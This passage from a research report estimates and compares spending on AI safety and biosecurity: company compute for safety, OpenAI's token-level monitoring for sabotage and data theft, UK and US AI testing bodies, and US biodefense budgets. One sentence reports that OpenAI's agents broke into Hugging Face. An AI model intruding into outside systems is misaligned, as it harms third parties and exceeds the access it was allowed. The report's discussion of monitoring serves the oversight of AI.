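OpenAI has since published another 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's models for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or sabotage. Simple detectors check every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the models themselves.

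The 20% is relative to the compute used by the monitored work, not OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work used 30 of every 100 units that the company runs, monitoring would use another 6. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* shortens this to "a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring", which readers could mistake for a share of the company's total.

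Monitoring is also a safeguard rather than research. OpenAI expanded it after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the company has a strong business reason to pay for it, much as it has for information security. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the system. The middle rule for company staff counts half of security work, so under that rule half of this compute would count as safety spending.

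Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to The Rundown AI. The figure doesn't show how much compute goes to safety.

### Three ways to value compute

An analyst can value a company's internal compute at list price, at the company's own cost, or at what the company gives up by not using it elsewhere. List price is the easiest to find, but it includes the company's profit margin. The company's own cost covers chips, buildings and electricity, but outsiders usually have to guess it. The company gives up nothing if the chips would have stood idle. If customers were waiting to use them, it loses sales, and if researchers would have used them to train a better model, it loses progress that may be worth more than the sales.

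The assumptions in the table are illustrative. One is that each of OpenAI's estimated 200 safety staff uses $2,400 worth of AI agents a day for 250 days a year.

| Method | Assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| List price | What customers would pay | $120 million |
| Cost to the company | 30% of list price | $36 million |
| Revenue given up, idle chips | No other use for them | $0 |
| Revenue given up, scarce chips | Customers would buy it all at list price | $120 million |
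| Training progress given up | Worth twice the list price | $240 million |

Idle chips are probably rare at OpenAI. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted its upcoming Astra model to more secure computer systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in a set of training workloads, the number of chips running Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, while the number running other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Compute that OpenAI gives to safety therefore probably displaces other research, which makes the last two rows of the table more realistic than the third.

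In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the team lost those people for the same three months, and each cost $1.5 million a year, the trade would be worth $150,000 per original team member, which is also the list price of three months of agents. At $600,000 a year per person, the trade would be worth only $60,000. The question was also hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to give up any colleagues.

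### How quickly the example goes out of date

The median understates total use because a few researchers use far more than the rest. In mid-August, the median was just over $600 a day, but the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940, or 1.6 times the median. If use was equally uneven in October, the $120 million in the example becomes at least $188 million. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest use at $23,000 a day.

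The choice of month matters even more. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median was close to zero in February and about $150 in June. At June's rate, the example gives $7.5 million a year instead of $120 million, a sixteenfold difference, larger than the gap between the company's cost and the highest value in the table. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the total value of this use was growing at about that rate.

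Some of the growth may come from more expensive models rather than more work. Between mid-August and October, the median dollar value quadrupled, but the agents' average running time rose only from 3.1 to 5.7 workdays for each researcher's workday. The comparison is rough because it is between a median and an average. Willison guessed that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

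OpenAI's figures also cover its whole research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so its safety staff may use more or less computing power than the median.

### How much compute could change the ranking

Agent use alone would not change how AI safety ranks against the other fields. If all 355 people in the middle estimate for company teams used agents at October's rate, their use would add $213 million at list price, or $64 million at 30% of list price. The middle total would rise from $533 million to between $597 million and $746 million.

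Training runs and large experiments could matter much more. If the leading AI companies together spent $50 billion a year on compute, a round number chosen for illustration, 1% of that for safety would be $500 million, almost as much as the middle estimate for staff, and 20% would be $10 billion. At 20%, AI safety would receive about $12 billion a year including staff and donations, more than the $10.2 billion that biosecurity gets under the high estimate of government spending.

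The reports about OpenAI's pledge are a reason to expect the share of compute used for safety to be much closer to 1% than to 20%. But they concern one team at one company in 2023 and 2024, and companies may now use far more compute for safety. Unless companies disclose more, compute is the item most likely to make an estimate of their safety spending badly wrong.

### Compute given to outsiders

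Some safety researchers outside the companies receive donated compute. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised UK researchers $250 million worth of compute over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) names the main recipients as the BOLD lab, led by Oxford, the SOFAIR project, led by University College London, and Imperial College London. The researchers will use the compute partly to test AI agents and find ways to reduce the risks from them, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026).

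Nvidia is giving U.K. AI safety research computing capacity rather than cash, through British cloud companies. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) says Nvidia had not yet settled which companies or on what terms. Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that Imperial gave no details of its projects. Nvidia also plans to invest in five British startups, but that money shouldn't count as AI safety spending because they work on such things as quantum error correction and brain disease.

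Donated compute should count at face value if the recipients would otherwise have bought the same amount at the same price. Suppose a university lab that planned to spend $10 million on compute receives $50 million worth for free. The gift saves the lab $10 million. The lab uses the other $40 million of compute for experiments it had not considered worth the price, so that compute is worth less than $40 million to the lab.

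Nvidia's own cost may be well below $250 million, but that matters less here because neglectedness depends on what a field receives. The same applies when an AI company gives outside researchers free use of its models. The credits may cost the company much less than their list price and still be worth that price to a researcher who would have paid it, though any credits that expire unused are worth nothing.

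Even at face value, the gift averages $50 million a year, which would add only 3% to 4% to what donors expect to give for AI safety in 2026. Little of it can have reached researchers in 2026, since Nvidia still had no agreed suppliers in mid-October.

Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody has published how much each of them gave, so it is unclear how much of the fund is company money or whether any of it is cloud credits.

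Governments also give researchers time on public computers, but not only for safety work. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes how the startup Prima Mente used Isambard, a British public cluster, to develop a model for studying Alzheimer's and similar diseases. Only the computing time used for safety projects should count as safety spending, not the cost of the whole machine.

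### What would make a share verifiable

To check a claim that a company uses some percentage of its compute for safety, an outsider would need to know what the total includes. It could cover only research, or also the much larger business of serving customers. The company would also have to state the period and the unit, because an hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one. It would also need a rule for counting work that serves both safety and another purpose.

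OpenAI's response to its security problems shows why that rule matters. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute in its Astra-class training experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI could truthfully have reported a safety share of over 50% for those experiments. But it had to run many of these tests before it could resume normal training, so the share would be much lower under a stricter rule.

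The records needed for such a report probably exist. OpenAI could say to a tenth of a percent how its chip use changed in a single week, so it could presumably also label each large job by purpose. An auditor could then check a random sample of the labels against what the jobs did. OpenAI already argues that companies should have to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself, and companies could report their computing power for safety research at the same time.

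In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR set a partial precedent for an outside check by publishing an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely partly on METR's judgment. An audit of compute could run into the same problem, since companies treat their training plans as trade secrets.

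### A fixed share of a growing total

Even if OpenAI had kept its 2023 pledge in full, the pledged compute would have shrunk as a share of the company's total. If total compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year, 2.5% after three and 1.25% after four.

A fixed share of current compute would avoid this, but it might not allow more research. If total compute grows eightfold and an experiment on the newest model also takes eight times as much, a constant share supports the same number of experiments as before, while a fixed amount supports an eighth as many. The share is therefore useful for judging whether safety work is keeping up with AI development. Calls for companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety reflect the same concern. The absolute amount matters for comparing AI safety with biological and nuclear security. If a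 company cut safety's share from 5% to 2% while its total compute grew tenfold, safety researchers would have four times as much compute as before.

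## Government budgets for AI safety

The British and American governments each run a body that tests advanced AI models and publish its budget, so public spending is easier to check than company spending on safety teams or computing power. It is harder to decide how much of the public money pays for AI safety, because governments also fund AI to help their own industries.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

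The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. DSIT says in a footnote that the later amounts should "maintain current operations". It calls all these figures a guide, because it can move money between years or take it from programs that underspend.

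The institute gets about 0.4% of the department's research budget for those four years, but that pays for a sizable team. By March 2026 it had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the department's annual report, DSIT (2026). It also publishes Inspect, free software for running such tests. The department describes the institute's job as assessing and responding to the risks of advanced AI, which is close to what donors mean by AI safety.

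### The US center's names and mandate

The American body began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to the news site MeriTalk, and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA rushed to comply with an executive order to adopt the term.

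The center's mandate has changed too. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The center's testing is more relevant to catastrophic risk than its name and list of aims suggest. The list doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and much of it concerns the success of American industry. But the center also does work that safety researchers would recognize as their own. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests money to test AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats.

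### The US center's money

For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, including up to $10 million through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST's own accounts put its AI budget at $56 million. They also show that the money Congress provides in a year can differ a lot from what NIST commits to staff and contracts:

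| Fiscal year | Provided by Congress | Committed by NIST | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51 million | $38 million | 67 |
| 2026 | $56 million | $70 million (planned) | 82 |
| 2027 (request) | $73 million | $73 million (planned) | 111 |

NIST committed only three quarters of its 2025 money that year. It presumably carried over the rest, which would explain how it could plan to commit more in 2026 than Congress had provided.

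Nearly all of the increase requested for 2027 is for the center. The formal request would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $27 million, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, puts the new total at $28 million. The difference is probably an adjustment for rising costs. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a briefing for a hearing, splits NIST's $17 million increase for AI into about $16 million for the center and $0.9 million for such adjustments, while the presentation seems to give the center the whole $17 million.

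Only $11 million of the center's $16 million increase clearly serves a safety purpose. It would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

### What Congress has proposed

In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give the center a permanent basis in law and a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. This is less than the administration requested, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

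Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needs. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure. Other amendments would bring the center's mandate closer to catastrophic risk. According to the House Science Committee, members agreed to add interpretability research and assessments of how far AI can do AI research by itself.

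The House appropriations markup included $725 million for NIST's laboratories, close to the $729 million requested. That total covers everything from quantum physics to fire research, so it doesn't show how much the center would get. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents NIST's AI research as a way to make the United States more competitive.

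Supporters of a larger budget include companies that the center would test. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations, among them universities, safety groups and software firms, urged Congress to increase funding for NIST and the center.

### A center without a leader or publications

The center has had trouble using even its present budget well. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of starting. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports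 had stopped (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

The lack of publications matters because NIST proposed to measure the center's success by them. It told Congress that the extra money would allow eight published evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year instead of five from 2029. The government can still learn from unpublished tests that a model is dangerous, but outside researchers can't check or build on them, and customers can't use them to choose a safer product.

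The center may also be losing its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

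The $10 million should still be counted because the field receives it. But an analyst who uses weighted effort should discount it, and should also discount spending on badly run biodefense and nuclear programs.

### Which programs pass the purpose test

The table applies the purpose test to British and American programs. The strict total includes only the two testing bodies. The broad total adds general work on making AI reliable and secure and a research fund that may overlap with the UK institute's budget. The table converts pounds at $1.33, the rate implied by the Associated Press's statement that the US center gets about an eighth as much as its British counterpart.

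| Program | Amount | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026/27 | £60 million ($80 million) | Yes | Yes |
| US center, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| Rest of NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | $46 million | No | Yes |
| Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | No | Yes |
| UK Government Cyber Action Plan | £210 million ($279 million) | No | No |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million ($665 million) | No | No |
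| US money for AI in scientific research | $5 billion | No | No |
| **Total counted** | | **$90 million** | **$172 million** |

The US center is the doubtful entry in the strict total. Its focus areas could justify excluding it as industrial policy, but that would lower the total only to $80 million.

The rest of NIST's AI work is largely measurements, guidelines and standards for the performance, reliability and security of AI systems. This work benefits users such as hospitals and banks, and some of it may carry over to more dangerous systems. An analyst who counts it as AI safety spending should count pandemic spending just as broadly.

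The Alignment Project passes the purpose test because it funds alignment research. The strict total excludes it because some of its money may come from the UK institute's £60 million and some from AI companies. The broad total counts the whole fund in one year, which overstates the government's contribution.

None of the three largest programs is meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. The Cyber Action Plan protects public services from hackers of every kind, and the Sovereign AI Unit exists to support British AI companies. The $5 billion described in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) is for using AI in science. Including all three would raise the total to $6.1 billion, about 36 times the broad total. Some of this money may speed up the development of more capable systems.

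The totals leave out two research programs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, which looks for ways to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe. ARIA will get £220 million in 2026/27 for all its work, which covers many areas of science. If Safeguarded AI received a tenth of that, a share chosen only for illustration, it would add $29 million to either total. The US research agencies DARPA and NSF run the other program, AI Forge.

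### How much public money changes the ranking

Donors and company safety teams spend $1.9 billion to $2.4 billion a year on AI safety, using the middle estimate for the companies. The British and American governments add another 4% to 9%, bringing the total to $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion. That is 1.7 to 2.2 times what biosecurity gets under the low estimate of useful government spending on pandemics. Under the high estimate, biosecurity still gets four to five times as much as AI safety.

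The exchange rate and the choice of year hardly matter here. At $1.27 to the pound, the rate used earlier for the UK's 2023 taskforce, the strict total is $86 million instead of $90 million. If the US center gets the $27 million requested for 2027, the total rises to $107 million. If it got the $100 million that Obernolte proposed, the total would still be only $180 million.

Spending by other governments is a larger source of uncertainty. Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, China and the European Union also have institutes or offices that work on AI safety, and the totals exclude them. If each of the six spent as much as the UK institute, they would add $480 million and bring spending on AI safety to at most $3.0 billion. Under the high estimate, biosecurity would still get more than three times as much as AI safety. The assumption is probably too generous, since the United States spends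 an eighth as much as the UK institute.

Public money therefore makes much less difference to AI safety than to the other two fields. A comparison of government spending alone would make AI safety look extremely neglected. Even the broad total for AI safety is about a sixth of the discounted $1 billion for nuclear security and less than 2% of the high estimate for pandemics.

### What the budgets miss

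A dollar of public money may buy more staff time than a dollar spent at an AI company. Most of the 34 new positions in NIST's request have salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. The $16 million increase comes to about $640,000 per full-time equivalent, including computing, contracts and equipment, compared with the $1.5 million assumed in the middle estimate for company teams. But low pay can make it hard to hire people AI companies want, and the House bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the center could employ.

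Access to models can matter more than pay. The UK institute has agreements with the major developers that let its staff test their models. An outside group with the same budget but no agreement might have to wait until a model was on sale, too late for a warning to stop the release. Under President Biden, leading American companies also agreed to share details of their models with the US center. In September 2026, President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration hasn't explained how it will check that they comply. The center could become less useful under such an arrangement even if its budget isn't cut.

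Legal powers can also give a small agency a large effect. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the US car safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The agency pays for the crash tests, but carmakers pay to design and build safer cars. The EU's AI Office is more like the car safety agency than the British and American bodies are, because it enforces legal rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models.

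If a regulator with a budget of $10 million required five AI companies to spend $40 million each per year on safety tests, AI safety would gain $200 million a year in private spending, twenty times the regulator's budget. That money belongs in the total for companies. An analyst who had already counted the companies' testing teams should add only the part spent on other things, such as outside auditors.

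## How much of government biodefense spending counts

Governments spend far more on biodefense than on AI safety, but much of the biodefense money would do little to stop a catastrophic pandemic. 80,000 Hours puts the useful part at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. US budget documents can help narrow that range because they list spending by program and often by disease.

### The main American programs

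Most government biodefense money goes through the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which pays for drugs, vaccines and tests against biological, chemical and nuclear threats. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), puts HHS spending on these products at $6.7 billion in fiscal 2025.

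The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund early research. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) then pays companies to take promising products through late trials. BARDA also runs Project BioShield, which buys products that have few other customers. The Strategic National Stockpile, whose inventory is worth $11.9 billion, stores these products and replaces them when they expire. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) track outbreaks and advise on who should get the products.

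| Program | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA advanced development | $1,015 million | $1,050 million | $760 million |
| Project BioShield | $825 million | $850 million | $725 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $308 million | $308 million | $308 million |
| Hospital preparedness grants | $240 million | $240 million | $0 |
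| "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" | $10 million | $10 million | $335 million |
| NIH biodefense research | $2,852 million | $3,497 million (request) | – |
| CDC work on countermeasures | $440 million | $410 million (request) | – |
| Two military programs | $523 million | $520 million (request) | – |

The first six rows come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), and their 2027 figures include staff costs that the request moves to another budget line. The NIH and CDC rows come from the multiyear budget. The last row is the total for two programs listed in HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program*. These programs are only part of the military's spending and also cover chemical weapons.

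Program names can be misleading. The request for 2027 would raise "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" from $10 million to $335 million, but nearly all of the increase would pay for stockpiling the ingredients of essential medicines and making more of them in the United States. Drug shortages would make a pandemic worse, but they also happen without one. In 2024, the same office flew in intravenous fluids after a hurricane hit a factory in North Carolina.

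The multiyear budget also contains a much larger number, which is an estimate of need rather than spending. The agencies estimate that they need $66.9 billion over the five years to 2029, about twice what they would get at current levels. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* puts the part for 2027 to 2029 at $53.5 billion, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. The estimate ignores competing priorities, so counting it as spending would make biosecurity look far less neglected than it is.

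### The Center for Health Security's classification

Researchers at the Center for Health Security, now part of Johns Hopkins University, spent years working out how much of the federal budget goes to biodefense. For *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) went through each agency's budget and asked officials about unclear items. They included programs with significant biodefense goals and excluded general disaster programs that don't mention biodefense, funding only for pandemic flu, and programs that protect only troops.

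They then divided the programs into two groups. A program was "solely" biodefense if it dealt entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians. This group included BioWatch, which samples the air for biological agents, and research on smallpox and anthrax vaccines. A program had multiple purposes if at least one major element was specifically about biodefense but it also had other goals. This group included hospital preparedness grants and NIH biodefense research, much of which helps with ordinary infections.

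The proposed budget for 2014 was $6.69 billion, of which $835 million, or 12%, was solely for biodefense. From 2001 to 2014, the total was $78.8 billion, of which $13.9 billion, or 18%, was solely for biodefense.

The strict share could change sharply without any change in activity. It fell from 34% in 2009 to 8% in 2010 because Congress had provided $2.2 billion in 2009 to cover BioShield purchases through 2013. Multi-year AI safety grants distort yearly totals in the same way.

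The classification was useful for studying bioterrorism, but it isn't a good guide to spending on catastrophic pandemics. It counts an anthrax vaccine even under the strict test, although anthrax can't cause a pandemic, and it excludes programs that deal only with pandemic flu from even the broad total, despite flu having caused some of the worst pandemics in history.

The center later widened its count to "health security", which includes pandemic flu and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated the total for 2017 at $12.9 billion. About 13% was for biosecurity programs against bioterrorism and 10% for pandemic flu and emerging diseases, or roughly $3 billion together. More than half was for programs that address multiple hazards. Another 20%, or about $2.6 billion, was for radiological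 and nuclear threats, so the full $12.9 billion overstates biosecurity spending.

Watson and Watson complained that nobody in the federal government tracked these programs as a whole. The center's own series continued at least until *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson et al., 2018). Congress then asked the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for a count. OMB's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) put the president's 2023 request at about $11 billion across 16 departments and agencies, excluding emergency money for COVID-19. HHS accounted for 59% of the request. The Council on Strategic Risks' *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), another successor to the series, charts American biodefense investments.

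Estimates of biodefense spending for the same year can differ a lot. Sell and Watson give $5.5 billion for 2007, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put that year's proposed budget at $8 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*. Part of the gap may be due to the difference between proposed and actual spending, and the two groups may also have counted different programs.

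### Applying the purpose test

The strict total for AI safety counted only programs that address the risks of advanced AI. The equivalent total for biosecurity counts only work against diseases that could cause a catastrophic pandemic, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. This rule is easy to apply to a program that studies unknown pathogens, but many other programs are harder to classify.

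Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so the only reasons to stockpile vaccines against it are a possible attack or accident. It is also contagious and deadly, and few people are now immune. The $283 million that HHS spent on smallpox in 2025 therefore passes the strict test. The $290 million for anthrax and botulism fails because an attack with either could kill many people in one city, but the disease wouldn't spread to other cities.

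BARDA pays to keep factories ready to make pandemic flu vaccine, mostly through contracts with companies that sell seasonal flu vaccine. This money counts because its purpose is to prepare for a pandemic, even though the factories make seasonal vaccine in the meantime. Government spending on yearly flu shots shouldn't count. The $313 million that NIH spent on pandemic flu research is a less clear case, since a better flu vaccine would also help every winter. The strict total includes this money, so it may overstate biodefense spending.

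**Hospital preparedness grants** help hospitals cope with a surge of patients from any disaster, including hurricanes and mass shootings, so they belong only in the broad total. The CDC's grants to state and local health departments also belong only there. Sell and Watson put the budget line containing the CDC grants at $658 million for 2014.

Testing sewage for known viruses such as polio is ordinary public health work, but sequencing everything in the sample to look for an unknown pathogen passes the strict test. If a laboratory does both, only the extra cost of the sequencing should count. BARDA has begun a similar project to develop tests for patients that can identify a pathogen without being designed for a specific one.

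Scientists sometimes make a virus more dangerous to learn how it could evolve, and an accident could then cause a pandemic. The purpose test counts this research because it aims to prevent pandemics. An analyst who uses weighted effort could give it a negative weight, as with AI research that advances capabilities. NIH spent $331 million in 2025 on basic research into pandemic flu, coronaviruses and threats in general. Removing all of it would lower the strict total by only 15%. Most of this research is probably harmless, but a single serious accident could do more harm than the rest of the program prevents.

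### A strict and a broad total

The table applies these rules to American spending in 2025. "Tools for many threats" covers NIH and BARDA work that isn't tied to one disease. The strict total includes a proportional share of overheads at BARDA and the stockpile, such as storage and staff, because the estimates for AI companies also include overheads.

| Program | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic flu | $637 million | $637 million |
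| Coronaviruses | $177 million | $177 million |
| Smallpox | $283 million | $283 million |
| Tools for many threats | $752 million | $752 million |
| Shared costs at BARDA and the stockpile | $302 million | $918 million |
| Antibiotic resistance | $0 | $1,071 million |
| Ebola and Marburg | $0 | $331 million |
| Anthrax and botulism | $0 | $290 million |
| Other HHS research, surveillance and regulation | $0 | $1,656 million |
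| Hospital preparedness grants | $0 | $240 million |
| CDC grants, at the 2014 level | $0 | $658 million |
| Other departments, 2023 request | $0 | $4,510 million |
| **Total** | **$2.2 billion** | **$11.5 billion** |

Both totals exclude $566 million that HHS spent directly on chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. The last row is the 41% of OMB's $11 billion that was for agencies other than HHS, including the military and the Department of Homeland Security. It is the least reliable figure in the table because it is old and comes from a budget request.

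Antibiotic resistance is the largest item for HHS, at $1.1 billion. Resistant bacteria already kill many people, and some could be used in an attack, but they usually spread too slowly to cause a sudden global catastrophe. The case for counting Ebola and Marburg is stronger. They are deadly and contagious, but outbreaks have stayed regional because the viruses spread mainly through close contact with sick people. Including them would add $331 million to the strict total.

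The strict total also leaves out the CDC's $440 million, even though ASPR labels all of it "threat-agnostic" or "multi-threat". More than half belongs to the CDC's center for immunization and respiratory diseases, which also does a lot of routine work.

A change of label at NIH could affect the total more than any of these choices. The 2026 request included a new line of $1.7 billion for "pandemic preparedness", while funding for NIH's other biodefense research fell by 37%. If the new line counts, the total of the first four rows in the strict column rises from $1.8 billion in 2025 to $3.1 billion in the 2026 request. If the new line is excluded because it is mostly old research under a new name, the total falls to $1.4 billion. ASPR warns that the NIH figures are an overestimate because they rely on a category that predates a recent change in research priorities.

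Adding the roughly $170 million from donors brings the strict total for biosecurity to $2.3 billion. AI safety gets $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion from donors, company safety teams and governments, so under the strict rule the two fields get about the same amount. Under the broad rule, biosecurity gets $11.7 billion. The AI safety total should then include everything that companies call safety, which brings it to about $4.5 billion. Biosecurity gets 2.6 times as much. None of these totals includes spending by vaccine makers.

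### Spending outside the United States

The biosecurity totals are too low because they include only one government. The UK Health Security Agency and the European Union's health emergency authority, HERA, also prepare for pandemics, as do several international bodies. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics, and the Pandemic Fund pays for laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries. Most of both organizations' work passes the strict test. The World Health Organization's emergency program also responds to wars and natural disasters, so a large part of its budget belongs only in the broad total.

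The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit clearly counts, but Ord puts the convention's budget at only $1.4 million, less than 0.1% of the strict total for US spending.

The broadest international count is much larger. *Follow the money* found that donors disbursed more than $165 billion between 2016 and 2022 to help countries prepare for health emergencies, or about $24 billion a year. Just over half of it matched the capacities in the Joint External Evaluation, the WHO's standard review of a country's readiness. Immunization received the most, and its share rose from 15% to 40% in 2022 as countries vaccinated people against COVID-19. Most of this money therefore fails the strict test. Some of it comes from the United States, so adding it to the broad American total could count some dollars twice.

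Under the strict rule, the comparison could depend on how much other governments and international bodies spend. If together they spent as much as the United States does on work that meets the rule, biosecurity would get $4.5 billion, about twice as much as AI safety. If they spent a quarter as much as the United States, biosecurity would get $2.9 billion, only slightly more than AI safety.

### What would help against an engineered pandemic

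Even the strict total may overstate the spending that would help in the worst case, in which someone designs a pathogen to spread easily, kill a large share of those infected and resist existing drugs and vaccines. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine would be useless against most such pathogens.

Very little money goes explicitly to unknown diseases. ASPR (2026) lists $10 million a year for a program on "Disease X", a placeholder name for an unidentified pathogen. That is 0.15% of HHS spending on countermeasures, and the 2027 budget request drops the funding. In 2025, BARDA spent $87 million on products that would work against many threats. Its experts estimated that it would need $4.9 billion for them in 2027, 56 times as much. BARDA has an obvious reason to ask for a lot, but few of its other programs have such a large gap between their funding and what officials think they need.

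Prevention also gets little of the money. From 2001 to 2007, the US spent only 2% of its biodefense money on keeping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring and using biological weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That figure is old, but most of the HHS biodefense budget still pays for treating or vaccinating people after a pathogen has appeared.

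Another complaint is that the spending favors medicines over equipment. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* argues that unnecessary rules limit which technologies the HHS research programs can support, and recommends that officials regularly look for non-drug defenses that work against any pathogen. Good masks and cleaner indoor air are examples, since a virus can't easily evolve to get through a filter. The CDC's workplace safety institute, which tests and approves respirators, gets $23 million of the countermeasure budget. In 2025 the stockpile closed two warehouses that used to hold protective equipment.

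Defenders of the wider budget reply that the response to a severe pandemic would depend on general capacity. Responders would have to recognize the outbreak, sequence the pathogen, run trials, and manufacture and deliver a vaccine, and a narrow program for engineered diseases could do few of these things alone. Some work on known diseases has already helped with others. BARDA used technology from its Ebola program to develop vaccines and antivirals for the related Sudan and Marburg viruses, and doctors have used smallpox vaccine against mpox.

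These successes all involved close relatives of a known virus, so they are weaker evidence about a pathogen that someone designed to be unfamiliar. Vaccines could also arrive too late. American factories can make 660 million doses of flu antigen, the active part of the vaccine, within six months of getting a suitable virus. That would help greatly in a flu pandemic like those of the past, but a faster and deadlier disease could do most of its damage before then. Hospitals would also fill up quickly, and if workers were too frightened to run the power and water systems, masks might save more lives than extra beds.

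The reply still shows that counting only programs with "Disease X" in their name would be wrong. One way to allow for general capacity is to count all of the $752 million for tools for many threats and only a fraction of the other $10.8 billion in the broad total. Counting 2% of that remainder gives about $1 billion, the low end of 80,000 Hours' range. Counting 10% gives $1.8 billion, and counting 50% gives $6.1 billion. To reach $10 billion with American money alone, each dollar of the remainder would have to be 86% as useful as a dollar spent on tools for many threats, which is hard to believe.

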